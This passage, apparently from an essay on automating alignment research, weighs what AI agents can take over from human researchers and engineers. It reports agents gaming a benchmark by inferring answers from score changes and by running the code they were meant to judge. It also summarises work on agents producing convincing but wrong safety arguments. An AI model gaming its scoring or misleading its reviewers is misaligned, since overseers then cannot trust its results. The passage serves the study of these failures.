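The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks and in a production system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the code results worse. Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they adapted it badly, since they tried only one simple way of scoring answers.

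The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had expected. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in their score. Others ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the answer without any help from the teacher. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. People had also built the datasets, removed shortcuts they knew about and decided what to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

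### Do the agents need an originator?

Chen and colleagues' later study had agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with 28 experienced safety researchers. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study team then built and tested. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after about six hours.

The size of the agents' lead depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods on deception closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human idea. The people also had one attempt each, while the agents had about 150 per problem.

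*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the study, compares 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which challenges the originator's role more than the engineer's. In April, however, giving the agents different starting points had helped a lot, mainly by stopping them from all trying the same few things.

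These results may not carry over to early-stage ideas. The ten problems all have benchmarks and a large literature, which the agents searched before they began. An originator with a neglected approach usually has neither, and may be the only person who knows what a good result would look like. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

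In a test closer to production, they had Claude Sonnet 5 spend 60 hours looking for training data to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the agent had been optimising for that same audit, while Anthropic's training has to achieve many other things at once. An outside team couldn't have run the experiment without access to an unreleased model.

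### What agents still do badly

Agents are still weak at designing evaluations. When METR asked models to design new ones, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates the newest models as "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from clearly below it a year ago.

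Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let an agent decide whether its own prototype succeeded.

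Yet these weaknesses may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65%. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Results on neat tasks can exaggerate how long an agent can work unaided. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note that its older tasks were self-contained and involved no conversation with a person. They therefore differ from the work of a building team, where conversation matters a lot because the originator may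 change the question after seeing the first result.

Skilled engineers seem to get much more from agents than beginners do. In MATS Research's interviews from late 2025, some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features alone. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent how to improve it, while junior engineers often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite.

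These impressions are a year old, and today's agents write better code. But a theorist who can't program is in a weaker position than the junior engineers, and may not notice that the agent has built something other than the theorist's idea. An experienced engineer becomes more useful to that theorist when agents write the code, because one person can now check and direct much more work.

### Errors that nobody notices

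*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing case that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. The argument distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the task has been completed, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. The dangerous ones are those on which people make systematic errors, because neither training on human feedback nor human review will correct those errors.

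Alignment research has many such tasks. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible, so they test substitutes, such as small models or artificial scenarios, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. They also have to weigh the evidence as a whole. Ten encouraging papers are much weaker evidence than they seem if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

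Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in agents' work. Training favours work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and together they can write more than anyone has time to read. Eventually they may use arguments that no person can follow. Later work would expose the errors in most fields, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before that happens.

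The Anthropic experiments support parts of this. The nine agents in April quickly settled on a few approaches when they didn't have different starting points, and in the later study 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. In another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. However, people also follow fashions, and Resolution's founders make the same complaint about safety researchers at the labs.

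Other evidence is more reassuring. Wen and colleagues understood the agents' winning methods and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. But they had an objective score, and they could report only the cheating they found. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors people would miss on a task without such a score.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out, such as having agents continue completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, or telling one team to hide errors for another to find. The second could give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a set of agents' papers, and reviewers find 16 of them plus 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the papers contained about 50 real errors, and about ten remain. If Bowkis and colleagues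 are right that real errors are harder to spot, more than ten remain.

The argument is strongest for the final decision to trust a powerful AI. A mistaken prototype usually wastes a few months, and another team can repeat the experiment. But the prototype becomes dangerous if a lab relies on its result, so agents' work needs much closer checking before it goes into production than during a first exploration.

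### Resolution's two filters

Two of Bowkis's co-authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, which expects most of its impact to depend on automation working well. Irving told Reed that theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Resolution is prepared to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if it can show that agents can explore many lines of research at once.

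The plan is to screen the agents' results with both theory and experiment. If agents propose a new form of debate, for example, a proof could show whether honesty is the best strategy, and an experiment could show whether small models learn to be honest. A method that did well in the experiment by luck would probably have no good proof, and a method whose proof is correct but relies on unrealistic assumptions would probably fail in the experiment.

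This should remove many false results, but some errors could pass both filters. If the agents define honesty badly, the theorem may be true and the experiment may succeed while the models still mislead people in ways the definition leaves out. Resolution's founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also expect much of the mathematics to be informal, so a program won't always be able to check it. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing false proofs among the errors models have already made.

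For this reason, Resolution wants people to keep choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Its founders compare this to universities, which give successful professors larger laboratories so that their judgement guides more work. At Resolution, researchers with good taste would direct many agents, and records of their choices might help train better models. A model from a different company could check an agent's work, which should catch some mistakes that copies of one model share. The founders aren't confident that any of this will work in time.

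### Which jobs remain?

| Task | What agents can take over now | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Most of it | Check that the code tests the originator's claim |
| Running experiments | Starting, watching and repeating runs | Set the budget and approve expensive runs |
| Choosing metrics | Suggesting measures and building them | Decide what counts as success and keep a final test hidden from the agents |
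| Judging results | Finding bugs and flagging suspicious scores | Decide what a result means and whether to stop |
| Obtaining computing power and model access | Comparing prices and drafting applications | Sign contracts and satisfy a lab's security requirements |
| Dealing with funders | Drafting proposals and progress reports | Make promises and answer for the money |

The first four rows follow fairly directly from the experiments. The last two are a judgement, based on labs and funders wanting a person or organisation they can hold responsible. Agents' help with judging results should also be treated with caution. In *Import AI 461*, Clark describes 82 research tasks that people find straightforward. In one, an agent sees five failed rounds of tuning and should recommend giving up. The best agent tested by mid-2026 scored 68.3% overall.

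An originator who programs well can now probably build a small prototype, like the first ones for inoculation prompting, without a team, but a professor with an hour a week to spare still needs help. Agents can finish dozens of short experiments between two weekly meetings, and somebody has to read the results and decide what to try next. The research manager's job therefore becomes harder and requires more technical knowledge than AE Studio now asks of its managers.

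Replacing engineers with agents may save less than one would expect from the price of an agent. Three engineers and a half-time research manager cost about $480,000 for six months at the salaries AE Studio advertises. If one senior engineer with agents could replace all three engineers, the staff cost would fall to about $205,000. Running five agents around the clock for two days a week would add about $137,000 at the April study's rate of $22 an hour, which included training small models, bringing the total to about $342,000. Running them all week would allow three and a half times as many experiments, but the agents alone would then cost about $480,000, as much as the original team.

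Teams built this way will have fewer junior engineers. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. But they are already short of senior people, who mostly developed their judgement by doing junior work. A consultancy that wants experienced engineers in 2030 will have to keep hiring some beginners now, and have them check agents' work alongside someone who can explain what they missed.
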